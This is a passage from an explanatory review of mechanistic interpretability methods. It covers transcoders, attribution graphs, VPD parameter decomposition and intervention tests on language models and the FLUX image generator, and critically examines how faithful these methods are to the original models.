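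Kamath and colleagues settled on an SAE for the residual stream at every layer. This keeps the error smaller but leaves the MLPs without transcoders. Effects through the MLPs are again estimated from gradients, and the estimates may hold only for one prompt, the problem transcoders were meant to solve. As of 2025, a graph could have exact linear edges through the MLPs or an account of attention with tolerable errors, but not both.

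### An agreement of 98.7%

Some published figures for open models are much higher than the 50%. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied how Alibaba's Qwen-3 models handle an AI assistant's memory. The models extract facts from a conversation, decide whether to add them to a store or change existing entries, and later use the store to answer questions. The paper reports that the replacement model for the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, chose the same top token as the original 98.7% of the time, and that the figures for the three larger models were between 97.3% and 98.7%.

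Better transcoders are an unlikely explanation. The 0.6B model's PLTs have 163,840 features in each of 28 layers, about 4.6 million in total. The 18-layer model's largest CLT has more features, and CLTs generally reproduce the original better than PLTs do.

Frozen attention, as Mao and colleagues describe it, can't explain the gap either. They detach the attention patterns and normalisation denominators when they compute gradients, which changes the graph's edges but not the model's output. Holding the patterns at the original model's values would be a different step, which could raise agreement in an uncorrected model by keeping errors out of attention.

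The choice of prompts probably helps. All of them end in a fixed piece of code that comes right before the answer. For decisions about the store, the next token has to begin one of four words: add, update, delete or none. If the test prompts came from the same pool as those used for the circuits, they also exclude cases that the model got wrong. Ameisen and colleagues removed confident predictions, but Mao and colleagues did not.

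But easy prompts alone would hardly produce such small differences in probability. The average KL divergence was 0.0004 for the 0.6B model and at most 0.0026 for the others. The full replacement of GPT-2 in the joint replication had a divergence of 0.33 before fine-tuning, over 800 times that of the 0.6B model.

Error correction would best explain the numbers. Mao and colleagues build their circuits from a local replacement model, but they do not say whether the agreement test included its error terms. If it did, the outputs should match exactly apart from rounding. The experiments used bfloat16, in which neighbouring values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. If the token scores lie in that range, rounding both models' scores independently would produce a KL divergence of up to about 0.0013, close to the published values. Rounding could also swap two tokens with nearly equal scores. At 98.7%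 agreement, the models differed on only two of the 150 prompts, which were split equally among three tasks.

The software also supports this interpretation. Mao and colleagues follow the method in *circuit-tracer*, a library for attribution graphs by Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025). The library's "ReplacementModel" object holds both the original model and its transcoders, so the name doesn't imply that the transcoders have replaced anything. In the library's example, a run that records feature activations returns "original_logits", the token scores before any intervention. Comparing those scores with the original model's would show near-perfect agreement whatever the quality of the transcoders. This remains an inference, because Mao and colleagues do not give the code for their test.

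Whether the test included the error terms matters for one of the paper's main findings. In the 0.6B model, Mao and colleagues found features that influence decisions about the store, but none with a detectable effect on extracting facts or answering from memory. They conclude that small models learn to manage memories before they can reliably handle the content, and they cite the 98.7% to rule out poor transcoders as the reason for the missing features. If the test included the error terms, poor transcoders could still be the reason, because the missing computation could be in the error nodes. Replacement and completeness scores for each of the three tasks would be a better check.

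## A four-layer model tested with three ways of inserting replacements

A transcoder receives altered activations in a full replacement model and the original model's activations in a local one, and it may do well under one condition and badly under the other. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) trained and tested transcoders under both conditions in a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The transcoders raised cross-entropy by as little as 0.18 nats when tested under the condition they were trained in, and by as much as 3.5 nats when tested under the other.

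The lead researchers work at Goodfire, and their paper proposes a rival to transcoders, so the comparison is not neutral. The model is also very small. Errors have only four layers to build up over, and nobody has yet repeated the test on a larger model.

### What each transcoder reads

Bushnaq and colleagues inserted the transcoders in three ways. Clean-input insertion replaces all four MLPs, but every transcoder reads activations from a run of the original model. In error-propagating insertion, each transcoder reads the residual stream with the earlier transcoders' outputs included. Single-layer insertion replaces one MLP at a time, and the score is the average over the four layers.

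If every transcoder copied its MLP exactly, all three methods would give the original model's predictions. The first transcoder's output would match the first MLP's, so the second transcoder would receive the same input as the MLP it replaces, and so on up the network. Four slightly imperfect copies should do a little more damage than one. But a large gap between clean-input and error-propagating insertion means some transcoders compute something different from their MLPs.

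The transcoders trained on the KL divergence between the original's final predictions and the replacement's, the end-to-end objective described earlier for single SAEs. These are the results for per-layer transcoders (PLTs):

| Training condition | Test condition | Rise in cross-entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean input | Clean input | 0.18 at best |
| Clean input | Error-propagating | 2.9–3.5 |
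| Error-propagating | Error-propagating | 0.32 at best |
| Error-propagating | Clean input | 1.6–2.2 |
| Single layer | Single layer | 0.13–0.19 |
| Single layer | All four inserted | 0.56–0.99 |

A rise of 0.18 nats lowers the typical probability of the correct next token by about a sixth, while a rise of 3 nats divides it by 20. Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) showed the same pattern.

### How layers come to depend on one another

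Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that transcoders trained together learn to compensate for each other's errors. Olah (2025) had warned in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* that a transcoder might reach the right result by a different algorithm from the original model's. Here that algorithm is spread over several layers.

A network with two layers and no attention shows how this can happen. Let the stream start at 1. The first MLP adds a copy of its input, which makes 2, and the second adds half of its input, which makes 3. Suppose that the first transcoder has too few features and adds only 0.8. The second transcoder can then copy its MLP or make up for the shortfall:

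| What the second transcoder adds | Clean input | Error-propagating | Second layer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 × input (an exact copy) | 2.80 | 2.70 | 3.00 |
| 0.6 × input | 3.00 | 2.88 | 3.20 |
| 0.667 × input | 3.13 | 3.00 | 3.33 |

Training on the final output would lead to a factor of 0.6 with clean inputs and 0.667 with error propagation. Each factor gives the correct total of 3 only under the condition used to train it. The exact copy gives the worst totals whenever the faulty first transcoder is present, so training on the final output selects against it.

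The example reproduces the direction of the effect but not its size. Most of the 3-nat rise in loss with the clean-trained transcoders must come from training the layers together, because unfamiliar input explains only a small part of it. The transcoders trained one layer at a time had also never received an altered stream in training, yet inserting all four raised the loss by at most 0.99 nats. That is not much more than the sum of their separate increases, 0.52 to 0.76 nats.

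Compensation may not be the only reason. In clean-input training, no transcoder receives the output of an earlier one. If part of an MLP's output matters only because later MLPs use it, a transcoder can leave that part out without raising the training loss. The omission does harm once later transcoders receive the altered stream. For a transcoder trained alone, the same omission would raise the loss, because the original MLPs above it still use its output. The experiments don't separate omission from compensation, though in both cases the transcoder is a bad copy of its MLP.

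These results apply to transcoders trained on final predictions. Ameisen and colleagues trained their CLTs on MLP outputs, which leaves much less room for layers to compensate for one another's errors. Bushnaq and colleagues did not run the three-way test on transcoders of that kind. The risk is greater for methods that fine-tune a full replacement model on its predictions. Transcoders trained with error propagation can agree well with the original in the full replacement model and still be wrong on clean inputs, which they receive in a local replacement model. The attribution graph would then have large error nodes. This might also help explain why, in the joint replication on GPT-2, such fine-tuning lowered both KL divergence and the replacement score, even though a lower KL divergence is an improvement and a lower replacement score is not.

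### Splitting the weights instead

The alternative that Bushnaq and colleagues propose, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), keeps the original's neurons and attention heads and splits up its weight matrices. Each matrix W becomes a sum

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

where every term uvᵀ is a subcomponent that reads one direction of the input (v) and writes one direction of the output (u). The remainder Δ makes the sum exact, and training keeps it small. The aim is that only a few subcomponents should be necessary on any given token.

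An earlier version of the method, in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), already differed from transcoders in what counts as active. A transcoder feature is active when its input exceeds a threshold. A part of the weights is active when it influences the output. In VPD, a second neural network estimates this influence by giving each subcomponent an importance g between 0 and 1 at every token. The method then multiplies the subcomponent by a mask

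m = g + (1 − g) · r

where r can be any number from 0 to 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 always stays in full. One with an importance of 0 may stay, disappear or shrink to any size in between, and the model's predictions should not change whichever happens.

The rule covers every combination of removals. Suppose one subcomponent adds 5 to a token's score and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so a test that only removes all supposedly unimportant parts at once would not detect that either matters. Removing just one shifts the score by 5, so VPD has to count both as important.

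Without this rule, a decomposition could be a lookup table. It could contain a separate set of weights for each training text, invented to produce the right output on that text and labelled important only there. Every output would match, but we would learn nothing from the weights about how the model works. VPD's rule prevents this because weights invented for other texts may be switched on at any time, which would spoil the output.

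Testing every combination is impossible, so training uses both random values of r and adversarial values, which a gradient-based search finds by adjusting r to raise the KL divergence from the original. Further penalties keep the importances low and discourage subcomponents that serve several purposes.

The finished decomposition covers the 28 million parameters outside the model's embeddings, including its attention matrices. It uses about 10,000 subcomponents, of which 205 are important on an average token. The number used seems to depend on the model rather than the method's settings. When Bushnaq and colleagues allowed between half and four times as many subcomponents, VPD used 6,500 to 7,000 each time, whereas transcoders used nearly all the features they were given.

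### Stability across the three protocols

VPD raised cross-entropy by 0.32 to 0.42 nats across the same three ways of inserting replacements for the MLPs. Unlike transcoders, it did not fail when the condition changed. PLTs with 16 active features per layer did better than VPD when trained and tested on clean inputs, raising cross-entropy by 0.23 nats against VPD's 0.42. Bushnaq and colleagues say a more faithful method should be expected to do worse in such a comparison, because a model that has learned to compensate for a particular pattern of errors will beat one that has not.

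At equal sparsity, VPD did better than transcoders trained in the usual way, on MLP outputs, under all three ways of counting active parts. But Bushnaq and colleagues concede that this comparison is arguably unfair to transcoders, because VPD trains on the final predictions, which the test also measures.

VPD is stable across all three tests, but its training may help explain this. The training masks random subsets of the matrices, which creates conditions much like those in all three tests, whereas each transcoder was trained under only one condition. Transcoders trained on a mixture of conditions would have been a fairer comparison.

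VPD also has an advantage in selecting its active subcomponents, because the network that estimates their importance uses the original model's activations at all 24 matrices and at both earlier and later tokens. Its published dimensions imply about 540 million parameters, 19 times as many as the weights it helps to decompose. If the error-propagating test used the same importances, VPD still selected its subcomponents using the original activations, while transcoders had to select their features using altered ones.

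VPD's flat score is also slightly unexpected for a set of imperfect copies, because replacing one MLP should do less harm than replacing four, as it did for the transcoders trained singly. With VPD, replacing one MLP raised cross-entropy by at least 0.32 nats on average, and replacing all four raised it by at most 0.42, so the errors of different layers must overlap or partly cancel. In a separate evaluation, keeping only the important subcomponents in the whole model, including attention, raised cross-entropy from 2.71 to 2.94. This rise of 0.23 nats is smaller than the rise for the MLPs alone. If the two evaluations are comparable, some of VPD's layers also fit one another, though far less tightly than the transcoders do.

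### Stronger adversaries

The claim that unimportant subcomponents can go in any combination holds only against a weak adversary. The table gives the KL divergence from the original after the adversary has had more or fewer steps to improve its choice:

| Adversary's steps | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that assigned equal probability to all 50,277 tokens would have a divergence of at most ln(50,277), or about 10.8. After 160 steps, the masked model is therefore much worse than this, even though the adversary has altered only subcomponents that VPD classifies as at least partly unimportant.

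Bushnaq and colleagues think a better decomposition could resist the adversary for much longer, but they argue that complete resistance shouldn't be expected. A network may hold many circuits that are idle on a given text and add a little noise. If 50 idle subcomponents each add 0.1 and another 50 each subtract 0.1, their contributions cancel, but an adversary that removes only the negative ones raises the total by 5. To limit this kind of selective removal, the test makes the adversary use the same values of r for all 128 sequences in a batch.

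They have no firm answer to how much resistance is enough, but they suggest that a decomposition should withstand the ablations and edits people are likely to make. There is a little evidence on this. They edited one subcomponent by hand so that the model would complete emoticons with a surprised face, though they admit they picked this example because it looked easy. *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a hackathon project on the same model, got better results by fine-tuning only the subcomponent labelled as specific to German. Both cases suggest that some subcomponents correspond to something in the original weights.

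The subcomponents also vary between training runs, which makes it harder to regard them as the model's true parts. When Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the training with different random seeds, the closest matches between runs had an average cosine similarity of about 0.5, compared with 0.81 for PLTs trained on MLP outputs. They reply that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. This is possible, but then no single decomposition is the list of the network's mechanisms.

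Another objection, raised by a reader in the comments on the forum post that announced *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, is that the circuits most worth finding, such as those behind deception, may be active on a large share of tokens. One of the researchers answered that VPD had found a pair of subcomponents that direct attention to recent tokens and are active almost everywhere. But the researcher conceded that the method would struggle to separate several circuits in one layer if all were active on every token.

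### Attribution graphs and computational graphs

Bushnaq and colleagues also draw attribution graphs, with subcomponents as nodes, and argue that explaining such a graph is not the same as explaining the network's computation. A computational graph specifies how to compute each node's value from earlier values, so one can run it on an input and get the output, whereas an attribution graph shows how strongly one node influenced another on one prompt. The objection is relevant to work like that of Ameisen and colleagues, who write of revealing "computational graphs" in their subtitle but present their results more narrowly as descriptions of the computation on chosen prompts.

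It is easy to see what a single number leaves out. The graphs of Bushnaq and colleagues calculate an edge as the slope multiplied by the source's activation (and by its importance, here taken as 1). At x = 2, these three functions all have an output of 1 and a slope of 1, so each gives an edge of 2:

| Function | Output at x = 2 | Output at x = 0 | Output at x = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x − 1) | 1 | 0 | 3 |
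| x − 1 | 1 | −1 | 3 |
| x²/4 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

The edge does not show which function the network computes or what the network would do with another input. As with attribution patching, the slope can also miss a large effect, for instance when an attention head already puts nearly all its weight on one token.

The argument is weaker against graphs built from transcoders. In these graphs, the edges into a feature add up to its pre-activation, and the feature then applies a known threshold. With the complete graph, including biases and error nodes, one could recompute the output for the prompt it was built for without the original model. But the error values and attention patterns come from running the original model on that prompt, so a new prompt needs a new run. Pruning also removes many of the terms in the sums. A transcoder graph therefore contains more of the computation than Bushnaq and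 colleagues' argument allows, but it still records only one run.

### A six-node graph for a pronoun

Experiments by Bushnaq and colleagues give more direct evidence that a readable graph can mislead. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 59%. They searched for the smallest set of subcomponents that would still predict "her" with everything else removed, and found six. These form two neat paths, one that carries the information that the princess is female to the next token and one that responds to the verb "lost" and favours a pronoun. The six alone give "her" a probability of 90%, and they also predict "her" when "lady" replaces "princess".

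An adversary that could restore any of the removed subcomponents, in whole or in part, cut the word's probability to below 0.05%. The six nodes are enough to produce the word, but they don't include whatever keeps other paths from producing a different word. When the search had to find a set that could withstand the adversary, it kept 150 subcomponents, and the word's probability under attack was 44%.

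Bushnaq and colleagues consider it a warning sign that small graphs often predict the answer better than the model does. The larger graph has the same fault. Without an adversary, it gives "her" a probability of 100%, compared with the original model's 59%, probably because both searches rewarded a high probability for "her" instead of a match with the original.

The adversarial test may also be too strict here. Sharing the values of r was meant to stop the adversary from fitting its choice to the noise in any one prompt, but that doesn't work when there is only one prompt. The researchers therefore let the adversary control only subcomponents that were important somewhere in the prompt, and switched the others on and off at random.

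Interventions on the original model provide a check that doesn't depend on the adversary. In a prompt with an open angle bracket, "< u , v", the model predicts the closing bracket with a probability of 55%. Removing the graph's second-layer attention outputs at "v" from the original model lowered this to 1.5%. In a run that kept only the important subcomponents, the same removal had no effect, and the probability stayed near 100%. In a run with adversarial masks, it fell to 2.1%. An adversary pushes the probability down regardless, so the close match with 1.5% is weak evidence that this run is faithful to the original. But the run without an adversary was plainly wrong, because it showed no effect from removing outputs that the original model needs.

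The same weakness may affect other circuits tested with a single pattern of ablation. The faithfulness scores for subject-verb agreement, for example, show that a circuit can do part of the task on its own, but not that each node outside it is unimportant.

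## Interventions on the original 18-layer model

Even when nearly all of the influence in an attribution graph passes through features, the graph may describe steps that the original network does not take. To check this, Ameisen and colleagues changed features in the unmodified 18-layer model and compared the results with their graphs. The graphs ranked the effects of one feature on another fairly well, with a correlation of 0.72 between predicted and measured effects. But when the researchers made the same change in the original model and in the local replacement model, the responses were similar one layer later and grew less similar in the layers after that.

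In these experiments, the original MLPs stay in place. The transcoder only supplies the vectors to add or subtract. To change a feature's activation from a to a′, one replaces the MLP output y(ℓ) at layer ℓ with

y(ℓ) + (a′ − a) · d(ℓ)

where d(ℓ) is the feature's decoder vector for that layer. Setting a′ to zero ablates the feature, and setting it to −a reverses it. Attention patterns keep the values they had before the change, so the experiments can't detect effects that depend on a head attending somewhere else.

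### How a cross-layer feature gets counted twice

A feature in a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) writes to many layers. Subtracting the matching decoder vector at each layer of the original model to remove the feature overshoots whenever that model builds up a signal in stages. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", for example, per-layer transcoders (PLTs) give a path of length 7 made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The CLT replaces this path with features in its first layer.

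Suppose that the first of three MLPs writes 1 unit in some direction, and that each of the next two adds a copy of whatever it finds there. The total goes from 1 to 2 to 4. A single CLT feature can reproduce this by writing 1, 1 and 2 units to the three layers. Removing the feature should bring the total to zero:

| Total after | Original | Fixed outputs, feature removed | Feature subtracted as the model runs |
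|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Layer 2 | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| Layer 3 | 4 | 0 | −4 |

In the last column, the second MLP has nothing to copy, so its contribution is already zero when the experimenter subtracts its original value. The third MLP then copies the resulting −1, which increases the error.

Constrained patching, which gives the middle column, avoids this. Ameisen and colleagues take the MLP outputs from a normal run, apply the change to them and hold them at the new values over a chosen range of layers, so no MLP in that range can react to the change. The layers after the range run normally, and the experiment tests how they react. In the example, one could fix the first two layers and check whether the third MLP adds nothing. Fixing all three would not test this, because the total would be zero by subtraction alone.

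The choice of range is therefore a compromise, because a short range delivers only part of the feature's effect and a long one leaves few layers to test. The range also blocks some real effects. If it runs from layer 1 to layer 5, the intervention may alter a feature at layer 3, but the MLP outputs at layers 4 and 5 can't respond to that change.

Iterative patching keeps these responses. It recomputes the features within the range from the altered residual stream and passes the resulting stream to the original model at the end of the range. But the responses inside the range come from the transcoder rather than the original MLPs, and errors accumulate as the method repeatedly encodes and decodes the stream. Ameisen and colleagues prefer constrained patching for testing a graph because it changes less at once.

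### Direct effects that could hardly fail to appear

Some predictions of a graph are almost certain to pass such a test. Suppose feature A has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5 to feature B. If the range ends at the layer where B reads the stream, ablating A lowers B's pre-activation by 1.5. This is because the experiment subtracts A's decoder vectors, which reach B's encoder vector through the same fixed attention weights used to compute the graph's edge. The result would be the same even if the original model used neither feature.

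Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that with frozen attention, steering experiments are "nearly forced" to confirm direct interactions between features, and a range that ends at the target's own layer guarantees that confirmation. The informative result is whether C and the token also respond, because the original model's MLPs have to produce those changes.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper on Claude 3.5 Haiku, describes two ways the test can fail beyond the range. Mechanisms missing from the graph may overwhelm a direct effect, or the original model may not contain the indirect effect at all. The paper puts most weight on changes in the model's output, which are easy to interpret and don't depend on how the transcoder defines its features.

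A graph can also leave out an intermediate step that the original model performs. Ameisen and colleagues saw a possible case with the Copenhagen prompt, where Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other over several layers in the PLT graph but not in the CLT graph. *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows the same kind of omission in a toy network whose true steps are known. Confirming the edges in a graph wouldn't reveal a missing step.

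### Ranking the effects of ablations

To test the graphs more systematically, Ameisen and colleagues took 20 prompts, ablated every feature in turn and measured the KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after. They then compared three predictors of the size of that effect: the feature's activation, its direct edge to the output, and its total influence on the output along paths of any length, as used in the replacement score.

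Total influence predicted the effects best, followed by direct edges and then activation. Activation's poor result is unsurprising, since a strongly active feature can write in a direction that matters little for the next token. Including the longer paths in the graphs made the predictions better than using direct edges alone. This is evidence that the original model contains at least some of the same indirect effects, because paths that existed only in the transcoder should have made the predictions worse.

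The correlation of 0.72 comes from a similar experiment on pairs of features. The researchers ablated each feature over three layers, starting with the one where it reads the stream, and recorded how much the activation of every later feature changed as a fraction of its original value. The graph might have failed this test even if all its direct edges were right, for instance because features that were inactive on the prompt could have switched on and compensated for the loss. In plots for three of their example prompts, few pairs had a large influence but no measured effect, or a large effect but little influence.

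The 0.72 figure is a Spearman correlation, which compares only the order of the two lists. It would be a perfect 1 even if every effect in the original model were a tenth as large as predicted. It also ignores direction. Influence has no sign, so Ameisen and colleagues used the absolute size of each change. A feature that suppressed another when it should have excited it would still count as a success. The average also includes later features that read the stream within the three patched layers. These features can receive only direct effects, which the experiment is almost certain to confirm. A graph with a correlation of 0.72 is a good guide to which features are worth testing, but it doesn't give the strength of each connection in the original model.

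### The same change in both models

Another test compares the two models' internal states instead of the graph's paths. Ameisen and colleagues perturbed the original and the local replacement model in the same way at a single token. They froze attention patterns in both models and allowed the perturbation to activate inactive features in the replacement. At each later layer, they subtracted the unperturbed activations from the perturbed ones to get response vectors u for the original and v for the replacement.

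The cosine similarity c between u and v compares their directions. The normalised squared error also depends on length. If r is the length of v divided by the length of u, and the error is divided by the squared length of u, then

‖v − u‖² / ‖u‖² = 1 + r² − 2rc

A replacement that did not respond at all would have an error of 1. These combinations show how the two measures can come apart:

| Cosine similarity | Length of v relative to u | Normalised squared error |
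|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 7.0 |

One layer after the perturbation, Ameisen and colleagues found a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and an error of about 0.4, the values in the top row. A typical response could therefore have pointed about 37 degrees away from the original's, with either about the same length or 60% of it. The similarity is far better than chance, since two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions have a cosine near zero. But the error is substantial after only one layer, on a prompt where the two models' activations had matched perfectly before the perturbation.

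The discrepancy then grows with every layer. The direction of the response worsens gradually, while its magnitude can go wrong "catastrophically", in the researchers' word. The bottom row of the table may be an example of this, since the replacement's response still points in roughly the right direction, but its error is seven times that of a model with no response.

Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation denominators cause much of the error in magnitude. For example, if the stream is (10, 0) and a perturbation adds (0, 10), the original model divides the new vector by its new length of about 14.1, so the normalised stream moves from (1, 0) to (0.71, 0.71). With the denominator frozen at the old length of 10, it moves to (1, 1). The two changes point in similar directions, with a cosine of 0.92, but the change in the frozen model is about 31% longer. The next layer receives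 this oversized change and adds an oversized response to the stream, and both carry through to later layers. The local replacement model therefore lacks the limit that normalisation places on the growth of a disturbance in the original model.

The result also depends on the kind of perturbation. Ameisen and colleagues tried random directions, the encoder vectors of features, and changes to features in earlier layers. Random directions may fall where the model's activations hardly vary, while the replacement is most sensitive to encoder vectors. Changes to earlier features are probably closest to what happens in normal use. The cosine similarity one layer later was mostly between 0.6 and 0.8 across the three kinds of perturbation and the various starting layers.

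### Better dictionaries without better agreement

Larger CLTs reconstruct the MLP outputs more accurately and match the original model's top token more often, but their responses to perturbations are no closer to the original's. The direction of the response was about equally accurate across dictionary sizes, with signs of a slight decline in the largest dictionaries. The errors in magnitude clearly worsened as dictionary size increased.

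The comparison with PLTs is similar. CLTs had clearly better replacement scores, yet the two kinds of transcoder were about equally faithful in the direction of their responses to perturbation. The PLTs even had a lower squared error one layer after the change, though errors in the largest set built up slightly faster over the following layers. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that the CLT benefits there from its shorter paths, since a signal that passes through fewer features picks up fewer errors. (They scaled the perturbations so that each altered the next layer by the same proportion, because the squared error is sensitive to their size.)

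Transcoder developers usually choose between designs by reconstruction error, sparsity and graph scores, but these results suggest that none of the three predicts mechanistic faithfulness well. Ameisen and colleagues hope to train for faithfulness directly. Their current objective rewards transcoders for matching the MLP outputs, but not for matching how those outputs change with the input.

### Why coarser experiments succeed

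The decay over layers seems hard to reconcile with the same paper's case studies, where interventions mostly had the effects the graphs implied. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer model completes the acronym with "DAG". Ameisen and colleagues grouped features into "supernodes", such as one for the word "Digital" and one for saying a word that starts with "DA", and reversed each group in turn. Reversing the features for a word suppressed the features for its initial. The "DA" group's activation fell when they reversed either the "Digital" or the "Analytics" group, as expected if it combines the two.

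In another case, the model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". The graph has one path from the name and another from the words "plays" and "sport". Suppressing either path had a large effect on the answer and a smaller effect on the other path, which is consistent with the two paths running in parallel.

These experiments are a much weaker test of the graph than a comparison of internal states. They change several features at once and check mainly whether other features go up or down. The researchers also tried several layer ranges for each group of features and reported the one with the largest effect. They acknowledge that the graphs make far more detailed predictions than such experiments can test. Ideally, one could predict how changing any feature at any layer would affect any other.

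A rough calculation shows why predictions can pass checks of direction even when the full predicted response is wrong. If the predicted and true effects are normally distributed, with a correlation equal to the cosine, about 80% of predictions have the right sign at a cosine of 0.8, and about 67% do at 0.5. For effects twice the typical size, the share at 0.5 rises to 88%. A case study focuses on a few large effects, and summing over a group of features can cancel some of the remaining error.

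The experimenters also choose the strength of each intervention. Setting a feature to zero often changes the prediction too little to notice, so Ameisen and colleagues commonly set it to a negative multiple of its original activation. In the acronym example, reversing the group for saying a word with "A" in second place barely affected the answer. That group contains only one feature, while the group for a first letter "D" contains six. Setting the "A" group to −5 times its original activation did affect the answer. Features added from another prompt often need activations well above their usual range.

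Ameisen and colleagues think such strengths are necessary because their experiments capture only part of each mechanism. That may be right, but strong interventions are weaker evidence about how the model normally works. Suppose the correct answer leads its nearest rival by 2.5 units, and a group of features contributes 1 of those units. Ablating the group leaves a lead of 1.5, so the answer stays the same. Setting the group to −2 times its activation subtracts 3 units, so the answer changes. This shows that the group can change the answer when pushed that far, though it normally contributes less than half of the lead.

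### From Dallas to Austin in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In the best-known case study, Claude 3.5 Haiku has to continue the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it correctly answers "Austin". The model might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it might have learned a direct association between the two cities. Lindsey and colleagues built the attribution graph, labelled the features and sorted them into groups before measuring any interventions. In simplified form, the graph contains these paths:

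- "Dallas" features excite "Texas" features, which excite features for saying "Austin".
- "Capital" features excite features for saying the name of a capital, which also excite those for saying "Austin".

The graph also contains a path from Dallas to Austin that skips Texas, which implies that the model uses two-step reasoning and an association at the same time.

To test the paths, the researchers suppressed each group in the original model:

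| Group suppressed | Groups that fell | Group that hardly changed | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dallas" | "Texas", "say Austin" | "Say a capital" | Capitals of other states |
| "Capital" | "Say a capital", "say Austin" | "Texas" | not given here |
| "Say a capital" | not given here | not given here | Words that are not capitals |

The changes in the model's answer are stronger evidence than the fall in "Texas" after suppressing "Dallas". Depending on the layers involved, that fall may be one of the direct effects that the method is almost bound to produce, but the changes in the answer are not. With "Dallas" suppressed, the model still names a state capital, but the wrong one, and with "say a capital" suppressed, it no longer names a capital. The request for a capital and the choice of state can therefore be disrupted separately, which a single memorised link from the prompt to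 "Austin" would not explain.

Substituting features provides stronger evidence than suppressing them alone. When "Oakland" replaces "Dallas" in the prompt, the graph keeps the same shape, with "California" features in the middle and "Sacramento" at the end. Lindsey and colleagues returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones. The model answered "Sacramento", although nothing in the prompt related to California. Suppression alone might have changed the answer by damaging the model, but damage would be unlikely to produce "Sacramento".

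The substitution shows that Haiku can use a representation of the state to choose the capital, and that the features labelled "Texas" and "California" can set that representation. It does not show how much of the original answer depended on this path, or that the simplified diagram is complete. The path's normal contribution is hard to infer because the shortcut is still present and the researchers suppressed features by setting them to negative multiples. When they substituted places that are not US states, they needed larger activations to change the answer, perhaps because those features fit less naturally into this circuit.

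### Planned rhymes and last digits

Other interventions on Haiku test effects over a longer distance in the text. Asked for a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", the model ends the second with "rabbit". The graph traces this word back to "rabbit" features that are active on the line break, before the second line begins. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed these features and added ones for "green", the probability of the last word changed only if they intervened at the line break. They then added features for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems and let the model write the whole line. The line ended with the target word in 70% of cases.

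The words between the line break and the end of the line changed too. For a poem about boxes of books, the "green" features led to a line about shelves that were "vibrant and green". A direct effect at the line break could hardly explain this, because the model had to write several other words first. The result says less about how Haiku writes poems in general, since the researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or the CLT may lack the features.

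Arithmetic allows a more exact test, because the graph predicts a particular digit. For "36+59=", Haiku's graph has one path for the approximate size of the sum and another for its last digit. The second includes a "lookup table" feature that is active when the numbers end in 6 and 9. The same feature is active in a list of references, where the model has to give the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Volume numbers and years rise together, so the year is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for two numbers ending in 9, the model's answer changed to 1998, which has the same last digit as 9 + 9. The feature had only a weak direct effect on the output, so most of the change must have passed through later features, where the test isn't trivial.

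Interventions on the input numbers gave less consistent results. Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6 of 36, and Haiku answered 98 instead of 95, as though it had added 9 + 9 to get the last digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the final 9 of 59 should give 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but Haiku answered 91. The tens digit stayed at 9 in both cases, which supports the separation into two paths, but the graph did not give a reliable rule for the last digit.

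Even when an intervention has the predicted effect, features may not be the right units for describing the computation. In the joint replication on open models, Lindsey and colleagues report that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structure. Other researchers have found evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them by trigonometric operations, but attribution graphs represent the same task as lookup tables for particular combinations of digits. Each lookup feature might correspond to a small region of a continuous structure. If so, changing the feature would have the expected effect on the answer, but a list of such features would still not describe the general rule the model uses to add.

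Lindsey and colleagues also warn that the published cases are successes. Their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say they aimed to run the validation experiments only after choosing which cases to study, which reduces the risk that they chose cases because they passed. But this doesn't make the cases representative of the other prompts, where a graph may be too incomplete to suggest an intervention.

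## Interventions on an image generator and on long conversations

Most of the interventions described so far were on language models answering short prompts. Researchers have since run similar tests on an image generator, on conversations of several turns and on a set of 82 factual questions. The tests differ in which model responds to the change, and in whether the researchers also made the same change to features that their graphs had not identified.

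### Thirty-two transcoders in FLUX

In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) studied FLUX.1[schnell], an image generator from Black Forest Labs. It is a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture over several denoising steps, in this case four. Each step runs the same 57-block transformer. The first 19 blocks keep separate streams for the image and the text, each with its own MLP, and the streams exchange information only through attention. Mazur and colleagues trained per-layer transcoders for both MLPs in the first 16 blocks, 32 in total, and left the other 41 blocks unchanged.

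They then ran the full replacement model, with all 32 transcoders in place and no error correction, on 512 prompts. They compared its results with the original's as latents, the compressed arrays of numbers that a decoder turns into pictures:

| Metric | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Latent cosine similarity | 0.784 | 0.796 |
| Latent mean squared error | 0.479 | 0.431 |

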